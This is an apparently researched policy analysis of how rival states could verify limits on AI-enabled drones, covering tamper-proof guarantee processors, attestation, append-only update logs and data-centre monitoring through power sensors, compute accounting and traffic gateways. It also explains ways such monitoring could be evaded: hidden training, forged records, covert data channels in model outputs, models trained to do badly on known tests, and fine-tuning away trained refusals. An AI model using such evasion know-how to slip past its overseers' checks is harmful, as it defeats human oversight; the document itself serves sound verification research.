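The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

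Besides reporting, a FlexHEG's guarantee processor could block software that broke an agreed rule, so the rule would hold even if the owner cut off contact with the monitor.

Petrie and colleagues designed all this mainly for data centres. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but think reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. They call using flexHEGs in drones "more speculative" than their other ideas. They say making sure that nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict is "a very difficult problem".

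A companion report, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists problems that designers would have to solve first. Someone would have to turn an arms-control promise into a rule that a processor can check. The other country would have to confirm that the processor controls the weapon, without learning too much about the rest of it. Even identifying a weapon is hard, because a chip may have no way to detect whether the drone it controls is dropping packages or bombs.

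Each country would also have to trust the processor itself. The rival would worry that a processor built by the weapon's owner could send false reports, and the owner would worry that one built by the rival could hide a way to spy on the weapon or switch it off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. They think that raising the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% would not rule this out. A locked chip means a delay for a data centre, but an air force would have to accept that a fault in its rival's processor could ground a drone or disable it in flight.

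Testing finished devices would catch some of the sabotage done during manufacture. In Aarne and Petrie's example, examining one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If the compromised batch is only 200, enough for the drone fleet in the earlier example, the same sampling rate gives an 18% chance.

### From small civilian devices to weapons

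Even with a trustworthy processor, the monitor would have to know that the processor still controlled the weapon. Attestation identifies only the component that holds the secret key, not the aircraft around it. If the owner connected the weapon release to a different computer, the original could keep sending correct reports. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon leave hardware tampering out of their security analysis, as is normal for work on low-cost sensors. For weapons, tampering would be the obvious way to cheat, so inspectors would still have to visit to examine seals and wiring.

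They would at least have more time between visits. Suppose each of the 200 drones had a separate checkpoint processor in a sealed enclosure, and a crew needed a day to bypass each one. Ten crews would again need 20 days for the whole fleet, so the 12-day interval calculated earlier would apply, with the same caveat about partial conversions. Attestation would cover software changes between visits.

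Measuring also takes time. In the ERASMUS tests, measuring 10 megabytes took 0.29 seconds on a 1-gigahertz processor, and the time grew in proportion to the amount of memory. At that rate, a 20-megabyte drone model would take about 0.6 seconds and a 10-gigabyte model nearly five minutes, or almost half of every 10-minute interval. A weapon with a large model would presumably have a faster processor, but a gun that defends a ship against missiles can't stop to measure itself during an attack. Carpent and colleagues let a device interrupt a measurement and complete it later. They admit that a cheat could use this as an excuse, since the monitor would need other information to judge whether an interruption was justified.

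Radio silence is easier to handle if the monitor can wait for the records. An uncrewed submarine that measured itself every 10 minutes on a 90-day patrol would accumulate about 13,000 records, which would fit in a megabyte and which a crew in port could download by cable. Keylime also has a suitable mode, described in documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, in which the device contacts the monitor instead of waiting to be contacted. The weapon could then report whenever its commander thought it safe. But the rival would learn what the submarine had been running only months later, too late for the records to serve as a warning, though they would still be good evidence of past compliance.

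Missing reports would be common even in peacetime. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* warns that patchy radio links make attestation of small drones less reliable, and that keys may be difficult to manage across large fleets. The agreement would need to state how long a weapon may go without reporting before inspectors can visit it. A limit of an hour would produce constant alarms from drones on exercises or in repair, but a limit of a month would let a cheating party keep a weapon from inspectors for that long.

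In a war, the reports would probably stop. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country could end verification at any moment if its guarantee processors report but don't enforce the rules. Processors that enforced the rules would keep working, but commanders would most want to remove them during a war. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner regularly installed an approved update, perhaps every three months. An army cut off from the approving body would then lose its AI weapons one after another.

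If drones reported hourly and a whole fleet stopped reporting on the same evening, the rival would have a warning within about an hour. But in the earlier example the rival needs seven days to respond, and a new file could make the whole fleet autonomous by morning.

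## Monitoring the channel that delivers updates

Remote attestation reveals a new file only after a weapon has installed it. A rival that monitored the update channel could learn of the file sooner, because several parties normally handle an update before it reaches a drone. If each drone also rejected every file that the rival did not already know about, nobody could convert the fleet overnight without first tampering with the drones.

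### From the build to the drone

An update to a drone's control software or model weights goes through five steps. The rival could observe something during most of these steps without seeing the file.

| Step | What the owner does | What the rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Engineers compile the code or train the weights | Nothing, unless it monitors the computers they use |
| Signing | An authorised office computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key | The hash, and which office signed it |
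| Logging | The office adds the hash, time, weapon type and stated purpose to a shared log | The whole entry |
| Delivery | The encrypted file travels by radio, cable or memory card | At most its size, timing and destination |
| Installation | The drone checks the signature and the log entry, then installs the file | An attestation report containing the same hash |

The drone holds a public key that can check the office's signatures but cannot create them. A valid signature proves that the file came from that office and that nobody altered it on the way. Armed forces need signatures anyway, to stop an enemy from sending their drones false updates. A valid signature doesn't prove that an update complies, though, because the office could sign a forbidden one.

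The rival can compare the hashes in drones' attestation reports with the log instead of watching delivery, which would reveal where units are. If a hash was logged before it appeared in a report, it does not matter how the file travelled. A reported hash that is missing from the log shows that the file came by another route.

The build is the hardest step to monitor. The log contains only the owner's description of each update, and an engineer could hide a forbidden function in a file labelled as a bug fix.

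### How an append-only log works

A plain list of updates would be of little use, because the owner could delete an entry before the rival looked. Engineers solved a similar problem for the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it confirms the site's identity with a signed document called a certificate. Companies that issue certificates sometimes issue one to the wrong party, so engineers created public logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not exist. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes an experimental version of the design and notes that it could record any kind of binary data.

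The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. If it holds eight updates, it hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. Changing any of the eight updates would change this last hash, which is called the root.

To prove that update 3 is in the log, the log's operator sends the monitor three hashes: one for update 4, one for updates 1 and 2 together, and one for updates 5 to 8 together. The monitor hashes update 3's entry and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result equals the root, update 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, are enough for about a million entries (2^20 = 1,048,576). If each of the 200 drones in the earlier example logged one installation a day, the log would take almost 14 years to reach a million entries.

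A second kind of proof shows that nobody has deleted or altered earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries when the monitor last looked and now has eight. The monitor has kept the old root, which covers the first four. The operator sends one hash covering the four new entries, and combining it with the old root must give the new root. If somebody had changed the early entries, the result would not match. Other numbers of entries can need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues put the maximum for a log of a million entries at 21.

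The owner could still keep two logs, one for the rival and one for the drones. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could show different users different versions, so they treat each log as a trusted third party. Each drone could instead include the latest root it has accepted in its attestation reports, so that the rival could check that this root belonged to the log it had been watching. Alternatively, the drones could require the rival's signature on every root. This would rule out a second log, but the rival could block any update by withholding its signature.

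An international body could also run the log. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, so they have more relevant experience. But bilateral treaties relied on the two parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, and rivals may not want to share their update records with a third party.

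### Software logs for phones and cars

Apple uses an append-only log for the software behind Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models on servers for iPhone users. These servers have to decrypt users' personal data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the hashes of all the code on the servers in a public log. Before a phone sends a request, the server has to attest to what it is running, and the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. An Apple engineer could not quietly install an unlogged version, because phones would not send data to that server.

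Apple also promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it so that outside researchers could look for problems. Few armed forces would publish their targeting software, so a rival would know that a version was in the log but not what that version did.

The two cases also differ in who owns the device that does the checking. An iPhone that checks a server belongs to the person whose data is at risk, but a drone that checks its own updates belongs to the party being verified. Two rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing to publish the checking code, which need not contain military secrets. Apple published the checking code for its own phones, according to SecurityWeek, and offered up to $1 million to anyone who found a serious flaw in PCC.

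Publishing code is not enough if the hardware running it has been altered, so Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when it reaches the data centre. In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it keeps an append-only record of all the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for guarantee processors from both blocs follows the same reasoning.

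Car regulation resembles arms control in that an authority approves a product that its maker can later change remotely. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect and whether any of them needed official approval. The manufacturer must also keep a register of software versions, with hashes or similar codes, from before and after the update. The authority can ask to see these records but must keep trade secrets confidential.

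Two details of the UN rules would be useful in a treaty. First, the rules count a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so an army under similar rules would have to log a new settings file even if the program stayed the same. Second, they provide for an identification number that anyone can read through the car's standard diagnostic port. The number must change when an update needs a new or extended approval, but it can stay the same after small fixes. An inspector could read a similar number on a drone without learning how often the owner fixes bugs.

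The car rules rely mainly on audits, though. To get a certificate, a manufacturer has to show that it manages updates properly. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. The rules don't require a car to reject an update that is missing from the register.

### Closing every other route

The weapon must reject any update that is not in the log, and there must be no other way to update it. Otherwise the log would be of little use, because it would record only the updates that the owner chose to put in it.

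A drone can check an update without a connection to the log. The proof is short enough for technicians to put on the same memory card as the update, together with a signed root. The drone then needs only the keys to check the signatures.

Other routes are harder to close, such as a technician loading files through a maintenance port or replacing a memory chip. PCC servers have no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine, and they cannot load new code while running. An air force that copied this approach would have to give up some convenient repairs, such as plugging a laptop into a faulty drone at a forward base.

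A drone could also end up running banned software by restoring an old version. The UN regulation requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. A drone with the same feature might restore a version that is still in the log but that the agreement has since banned. The log would therefore have to record when a version is banned, and the drone would have to check the log before restoring one.

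The owner could also build the drone to accept updates signed with a second, secret key. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the component that checks updates, but it could be small and change rarely, like the checkpoint that Mittelsteadt proposes. If it took as long to bypass as that checkpoint, inspectors could keep to the 12-day interval calculated earlier. They would also have to renew the component's protection from time to time. The Pentagon's definition of anti-tamper techniques, which Mittelsteadt quotes, requires them to last only until a newer version replaces the technology they protect.

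### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty provides a precedent for monitoring a channel instead of a stockpile. From July 1988, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet Union's Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which reproduces an official history, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors there day and night for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

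Votkinsk still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the missile left the plant in a similar canister and railcar. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Soviet negotiators proposed that the Americans weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

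The Americans wanted to X-ray the railcars with a machine called CargoScan, but FAS records that a year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and finish the buildings for it. Lifflander (2015) describes how a missile left the plant in March 1990 while the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready, and calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. Monitoring at Votkinsk nevertheless continued until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

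Drawing on this experience, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main form of verification for AI, with on-site inspections to investigate anything unusual. But they warn that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. At that rate, a machine that took as long to install as CargoScan could be out of date before it began operating.

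The comparison with Votkinsk fails in three ways. A missile needs a railcar and a gate large enough for it, and inspectors at Magna could ignore any cargo smaller than an agreed size. A file that removes a drone's confirmation rule might be small enough for an engineer to carry out of a building in a pocket. That file can also convert every drone of its type, whereas a missile that slipped past inspectors added only one weapon. Finally, the Americans could open a canister to settle their doubts, but the rival cannot tell from a hash what a file does.

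Because software can leave a factory in so many ways, it makes more sense to put the component that checks updates on the weapon itself. A forbidden file could travel by any route, but it would still have to pass that check before it could run.

### Three classes of notification

The rival can tell from a log entry that something has changed, but not whether to worry. An agreement could therefore require the owner to put each update into one of three classes. The periods below suit the earlier example, in which the rival needs one day to analyse a change and seven days to respond.

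| Class | Example | When the owner gives notice | What the rival may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | New maps, or a bug fix outside the weapon-release software | Log entry before installation | Examine a few updates of its choice each year |
| Material | A change to the weapon-release software or the confirmation rule | Eight days before installation | Inspect the change and record a new baseline |
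| Emergency | A fix for a new kind of enemy jamming | Log entry before installation, explanation within 24 hours | Examine the update afterwards |

Eight days' notice would meet the Nitze standard for any material change that the owner declared honestly. It would give the rival time to object or prepare, though it would not make a forbidden change legal.

Existing systems contain most of these elements. The UN rules let a manufacturer cover a group of similar updates with a single notice to the driver, which can include how critical the updates are. Certificate issuers can log a certificate before they issue it. US-Soviet arms control treaties came to combine satellite monitoring with data exchanges and on-site inspections, as UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) recounts. The pace would be new, since some weapons might need several notices a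 week.

### Deciding what is material

Under the UN regulation for cars, the manufacturer first assesses whether an update adds, alters or enables a function that was not present or enabled when the authority approved the car, and whether the earlier test results still cover the updated car. The authority makes the final decision, and can accept the change under the existing approval or demand a further test report.

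The first question would work well for a drone's confirmation rule, because removing the rule enables a function that inspectors had found to be disabled. The second is awkward for retraining. A targeting model with new weights may have exactly the same functions as before, but nobody can be sure that the old test results still apply, so on a strict reading every retraining would be material.

Lawyers face the same difficulty when an army modifies a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal to use, but it does not specify how much an existing weapon has to change before it counts as new. The United States is not a party and has its own rules. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes one review of whether a weapon could be used lawfully and another of whether an autonomous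 weapon meets Pentagon policy. Both rely on testing to establish what the weapon can do.

Wood and Hamilton note that this testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version. They do not think cutting bureaucracy would solve the problem, because small changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour in significant, hard-to-interpret ways. They suggest putting legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review continues throughout development instead of starting when the weapon is ready. Companies would decide whether the advisers took part, and the proposal is meant to speed up reviews within NATO countries. Still, an army that tested its models continuously would already have evidence when it had to classify an update for a rival.

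Rivals have no authority above them to make the final decision, and both have reasons to misuse the classes. The owner would like to call everything routine. The rival could slow down the owner's programme by insisting that everything was material. They would do better to agree on a simple test beforehand, based on what an update can reach:

1. If an update changes the weapon-release software, the operator-confirmation settings or the component that checks updates, it is material, however small it is.
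2. If it changes a model or program that cannot send commands to the weapon release, it is routine, unless the agreement limits what that model may do.
3. If the agreement does limit a model's abilities, the owner runs an agreed set of tests on the new version. The update is material if the results fall outside an agreed range.

The two sides would then argue mostly about the third rule, because the owner could train a model to do badly on tests it had seen. They would need some secret test questions and a way to run them without revealing the model. For the first two rules, inspectors need only understand the drone's wiring and its checkpoint.

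The owner would classify each update, and the rival could challenge a limited number of them. Eight random challenges a year, the same as the number of canister openings at Votkinsk, would have only a 16% chance of finding one mislabelled update among 50 logged as routine that year. Challenges would work better if the rival had a reason to pick a particular update, such as field trials shortly before it. The two governments could take disputes to a joint commission, as they did with problems at the Votkinsk gate, but if it met every few months, it would often be discussing software that the owner had already replaced.

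### Patches during a war

Urgent wartime patches are the hardest case because commanders would not accept eight days' notice for them. If an enemy learns to jam a drone's navigation, the drone's owner may lose aircraft every day until engineers fix the problem. Ukraine adapts its software in days, as Wood and Hamilton note, and the US Air Force wing described earlier already updates some electronic warfare systems within three hours.

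Logging an update need not cause much delay, since an office can add its hash to the log in seconds if it can reach the log. Certificate logs allow for delays by issuing a signed timestamp when they receive a certificate, which browsers can accept before the full proof is available. If the certificate never appears in the log, the timestamp is evidence that the log's operator failed to add it. A drone could likewise install an urgent patch with only a timestamp and check the full proof later. The drone's owner would still want to keep the log on its own territory and send a copy to the rival, so that nobody could stop its updates by cutting a cable.

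This might work if the owner were fighting a third country. The rival would learn that a patch existed and, within a day, roughly what it was for. The owner would have to trust the rival not to tell the third country, and could reasonably ask to disclose only the patch's class and hash until the fighting had moved on.

However, a government preparing a surprise attack could use the emergency class as cover. It could label a forbidden update as an anti-jamming fix, install it across the fleet overnight and explain the update the next day. The rival would then need a week to respond. Limiting the number of emergency updates would not prevent this, because a single update would be enough. An honest army might also exceed the limit in its first week of fighting.

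A better safeguard is to keep emergency updates out of the weapon-release software. The component that checks updates could accept emergency ones only for navigation, communications and other parts that cannot fire a weapon. A sudden run of emergency entries might still alarm the rival, but none of them could remove the operator's control.

If the weapon-release software itself failed in combat, the owner would have to wait eight days for a repair under this safeguard or break the agreement. A government that was losing drones or soldiers would probably break it. Negotiators could shorten the wait by allowing inspectors to examine such a repair immediately, but only if inspectors were nearby and the owner was willing to admit them to a base during a war.

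If the two signatories fought each other, the notices and attestation reports would stop, and crews would start bypassing the components that check updates. A government planning to start the war would want to finish the bypassing beforehand. This would take about 20 days for the fleet in the example, so inspectors would have their best chance of noticing it in the last weeks before the war.

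## Monitoring retraining and model swaps in data centres

A rival that relies on an update log learns of a new file only when an office signs it. Before then, if the file contains a retrained model, engineers will have trained that model, usually on AI chips in a data centre. A rival that monitored those chips could learn of the change during training.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 30 days, and monitors notice it on day 2 and spend a day analysing it. The rival then has 27 days to respond before the model is finished, far more than the seven it needs in the earlier example. If the rival monitored only the drones, it would get no warning until the night of the installation.

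Monitoring data centres helps only if the forbidden change needs training. An engineer could delete the drone's confirmation rule on a laptop. The owner might also have trained the forbidden weights a year before monitoring began. If training takes six hours, noticing it on day 2 is too late. The value of monitoring therefore depends mainly on how much computing a forbidden change requires.

### Four checks and six layers

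*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, assumes that a country declares how it uses its AI chips. Its rival then has to confirm that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A country that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these checks.

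They identify six largely independent "layers" of verification, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

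They also limited their study to projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They include limits on military models among the rules that states might verify, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. The small models that Ukrainian companies train for cheap drone chips are probably well below their threshold.

### A register of chips

Monitors have to locate AI chips before they can watch them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so their supply chain is comparatively easy to monitor. Data centres are harder to find because several scattered sites can work together on one model.

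Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if countries gave inspectors access. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it to answer from elsewhere.

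Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and suggest that owners of small quantities might be exempt. This exemption is reasonable for an agreement about the largest AI models, but in an agreement about weapons it could cover all the chips an army needs to retrain a drone's AI model.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Once the chips are on a register, monitors can use compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work their owner declared. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner can show that declared work used 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 remain for anything else.

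A busy chip may be doing much less work than it could. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to about 90%. An owner could therefore declare a slow, wasteful job and use the spare capacity to run something else.

A power meter gives some information about how much work a chip is doing, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how informative power readings are for Nvidia A100 chips. Even if the monitors know which number format the declared work used, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster, less precise format. This is a theoretical worst case, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

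Monitors could reduce the worst case to about 34% by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, which nobody yet has a deployable way to observe. The figure falls to 5.9% under the study's strictest assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads the researchers measured.

The researchers did not extend their result from one chip to a whole data centre. If the same share applied, a 1,000-chip data centre could still hide the equivalent of about 42,000 chip-hours a month. A hypothetical fine-tune that occupied eight chips for a day would use 192 chip-hours, so the owner could hide more than 200 such fine-tunes a month.

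### Re-running a sample of the work

Compute accounting works only if the declared work took place. Monitors can test this by dividing the work into units, such as the training between one saved copy of the weights and the next. They choose some units at random and rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust. If a result does not match the owner's record, the owner may have been doing something else at the time.

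Suppose the owner disguises a forbidden job as n units of permitted work, and monitors re-run a share s of all units. The chance that they pick at least one false unit is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

| False units | Chance of picking one if monitors re-run 1% | Share to re-run for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

If a unit is one hour's work on an eight-chip server, a forbidden run on 100 servers completes 300 units in three hours. Monitors who re-ran their samples promptly would probably find it on the first day of a month-long run. A fine-tune that took one server ten hours would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. To catch it 95% of the time, the monitors would have to re-run about a quarter of all units, and their trusted data centre would need to be about a quarter the size of the owner's.

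Those odds hold only if monitors can recognise a false unit when they re-run it. Even a re-run of a genuine unit may differ slightly from the original, because the results depend on the hardware and on small random effects. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, concludes that bit-for-bit replay is difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed. Cryptographic proofs could replace re-running, but for large models they still require too much computation for routine use. Monitors would therefore have to accept approximate matches and decide how large a difference should count as suspicious.

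An owner might also invent records of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues describe defences from earlier research, such as requiring a verifiably random order for the training data and checking that the model remembers the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order is also impossible when a model produces its own training data as it learns, for instance by practising in a simulator, a natural way to train a drone to fly.

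Re-running works much better for declared fine-tunes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that stores hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning. An auditor later picks certain layers and training steps, and secure hardware repeats only those. Two rivals could use something similar to check that a weekly retraining used the declared data, but it would not help them find an undeclared fine-tune.

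Small fine-tunes also weaken a proposal that does not depend on monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, but anyone who holds a model's weights can remove trained refusals with a small fine-tune.

### Recognising training from its power use

Sensors may be better at finding short jobs because they can run continuously. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software could distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data, even for models that were new to it.

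The hardest case to detect was a small fine-tune disguised among ordinary work. The software caught it 48–88% of the time when it had no examples of that disguise, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect a brief dip in power that training causes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) found that training on many chips at once is harder to hide because the chips also have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. However, the method uses the chips' own readings, which a dishonest owner could forge.

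In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of chip but recorded only permitted work and had software flag anything unlike it, so monitors did not need to guess how a cheat might disguise training. The software caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the main test, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

This is the best evidence so far that monitors could detect a small fine-tune, but it comes from one chip running one small model. Kimpson did not test the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. His system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, although an estimate based on a single alarm could be far off. If the owner secretly trains a model while the monitors are recording "permitted" work, the software may also later classify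 hidden training as normal, with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson recommends supervising the recording and then testing the system with training that closely resembles permitted work.

A meter on a whole data centre would be simpler to install. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham report that they could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, they could still detect at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

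All the power data in that study came from simulations. The simulations also included several small training runs and fine-tunes in the background, which together used about a tenth of the peak power, but the method was meant to detect only the main run. A meter set up this way could miss the retraining of a drone model.

If the agreement allowed some retraining, even a perfect training detector would not show whether a particular training run was permitted. Training a model to recognise tanks would probably use power in much the same way as training it to recognise ambulances, so monitors would still have to examine the training data or re-run some of the training.

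### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Another option is to let the owner compute in private but record all the traffic in and out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device that would work as follows:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
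2. The gateway overwrites parts of the data packets that could carry hidden messages, and sends the packets on at fixed times so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents. The rival receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether it produces the recorded output.

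Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what the other's equipment is doing. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's.

The design develops earlier ideas, including the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which also commit a data centre to a record of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one, whatever the total number of records. But 100 servers complete 72,000 units in a month, and ten false units would be only 0.014% of that total. If each unit had one record, 3,200 checks would have about a 36% chance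 of finding a false one.

An owner could still get some hidden messages through by encoding data in the slight variations that occur in an AI model's answers for technical reasons. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The 20-megabyte drone model mentioned earlier would take four seconds, or a little over an hour from a data centre with 200 chips. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the researchers point to recent progress on that.

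The gateway would also miss an engineer who walked out with a memory card, so the design assumes that somebody monitors the site physically. The design was intended for data centres that serve outside customers. A military training centre might send out very little data, which would make its traffic easier to check but would not make it harder to smuggle data out on a memory card.

Taps between the chips inside the data centre would reveal more about the work being done. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version would require redesigned hardware next to the chips, and that monitors could not use the data if it was encrypted and the owner withheld the key.

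Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead of recording them. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But it would do little to prevent small fine-tunes, because 128 chips are more than enough to fine-tune a small drone model.

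### Checking what the chips hold

Monitors could also look for forbidden work in the chips' memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals in which the owner regularly saves copies of the weights during training, and inspectors compare the logs from a sample of chips with the declared training record. A flexHEG processor beside each chip could save the copies itself and, as Petrie and colleagues propose, issue "receipts" showing which data the chip had processed and how. A short job might fit between two copies and be missed, which is also a risk with a drone that measures itself every ten minutes.

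Memory checks would be particularly useful for model swaps, which need no training. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, the suppliers of the new models had already trained them, so a monitor looking for military training runs would have found none. A gateway could hash the new weights as they arrived. If the data centre already held both models, monitors would have to check which one was in memory, or re-run some prompts on the declared model and compare the answers.

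Re-running answers works well when a forbidden model has completely replaced the old one. Every answer then comes from the forbidden model, so a single re-run could reveal the swap if the two models' answers differ enough. But if the owner used the forbidden model for only ten requests, re-running 1% of the answers would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them.

### What exists today

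Researchers have tested some of these methods on real chips, but others exist only as designs.

| Method | Current state | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by hand | Ready to start, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | Permission to enter, and the location of older chips |
| Sensor on each chip | Tested on one H200 (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Tests on many chips and against a cheat who adapts |
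| Meter on a data centre | Simulated | Measurements at a real site |
| Re-running samples | Limited experiments (Baker and colleagues) | A data centre both sides trust, and better tests for fake records |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Design and software simulation (Cankaya and colleagues) | A working device |
| Memory checks by flexHEG processors | Design | Up to two years of design and testing for one version (Scher and Thiergart) |

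Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the field as a whole, saying that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still need years of research.

Several chip makers, including Nvidia and Huawei, already sell or plan chips with security features that could help with monitoring. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. Fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips, and 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monitors could instead attach some external devices to existing chips, but these would give less precise results. The researchers consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the quickest methods to set up, though they cannot say how well these would work.

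### Hidden sites and small teams

All the technical methods except the chip register apply only to data centres the monitors know about. Satellites may miss one that is underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together. A hidden site for fine-tuning drones could be much smaller, perhaps a single server in an office.

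Small projects also leave fewer people to report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A military fine-tune might need only a few engineers, whom the government could choose for their loyalty.

### Getting more from less computing

Training also becomes more efficient over time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely stop countries from doing what a given amount of computing makes possible. If the computing needed for a particular ability halved every year, a job that took 300 units today would take about nine in five years. At a 1% re-run rate, the chance of catching it would fall from 95% to about 9%.

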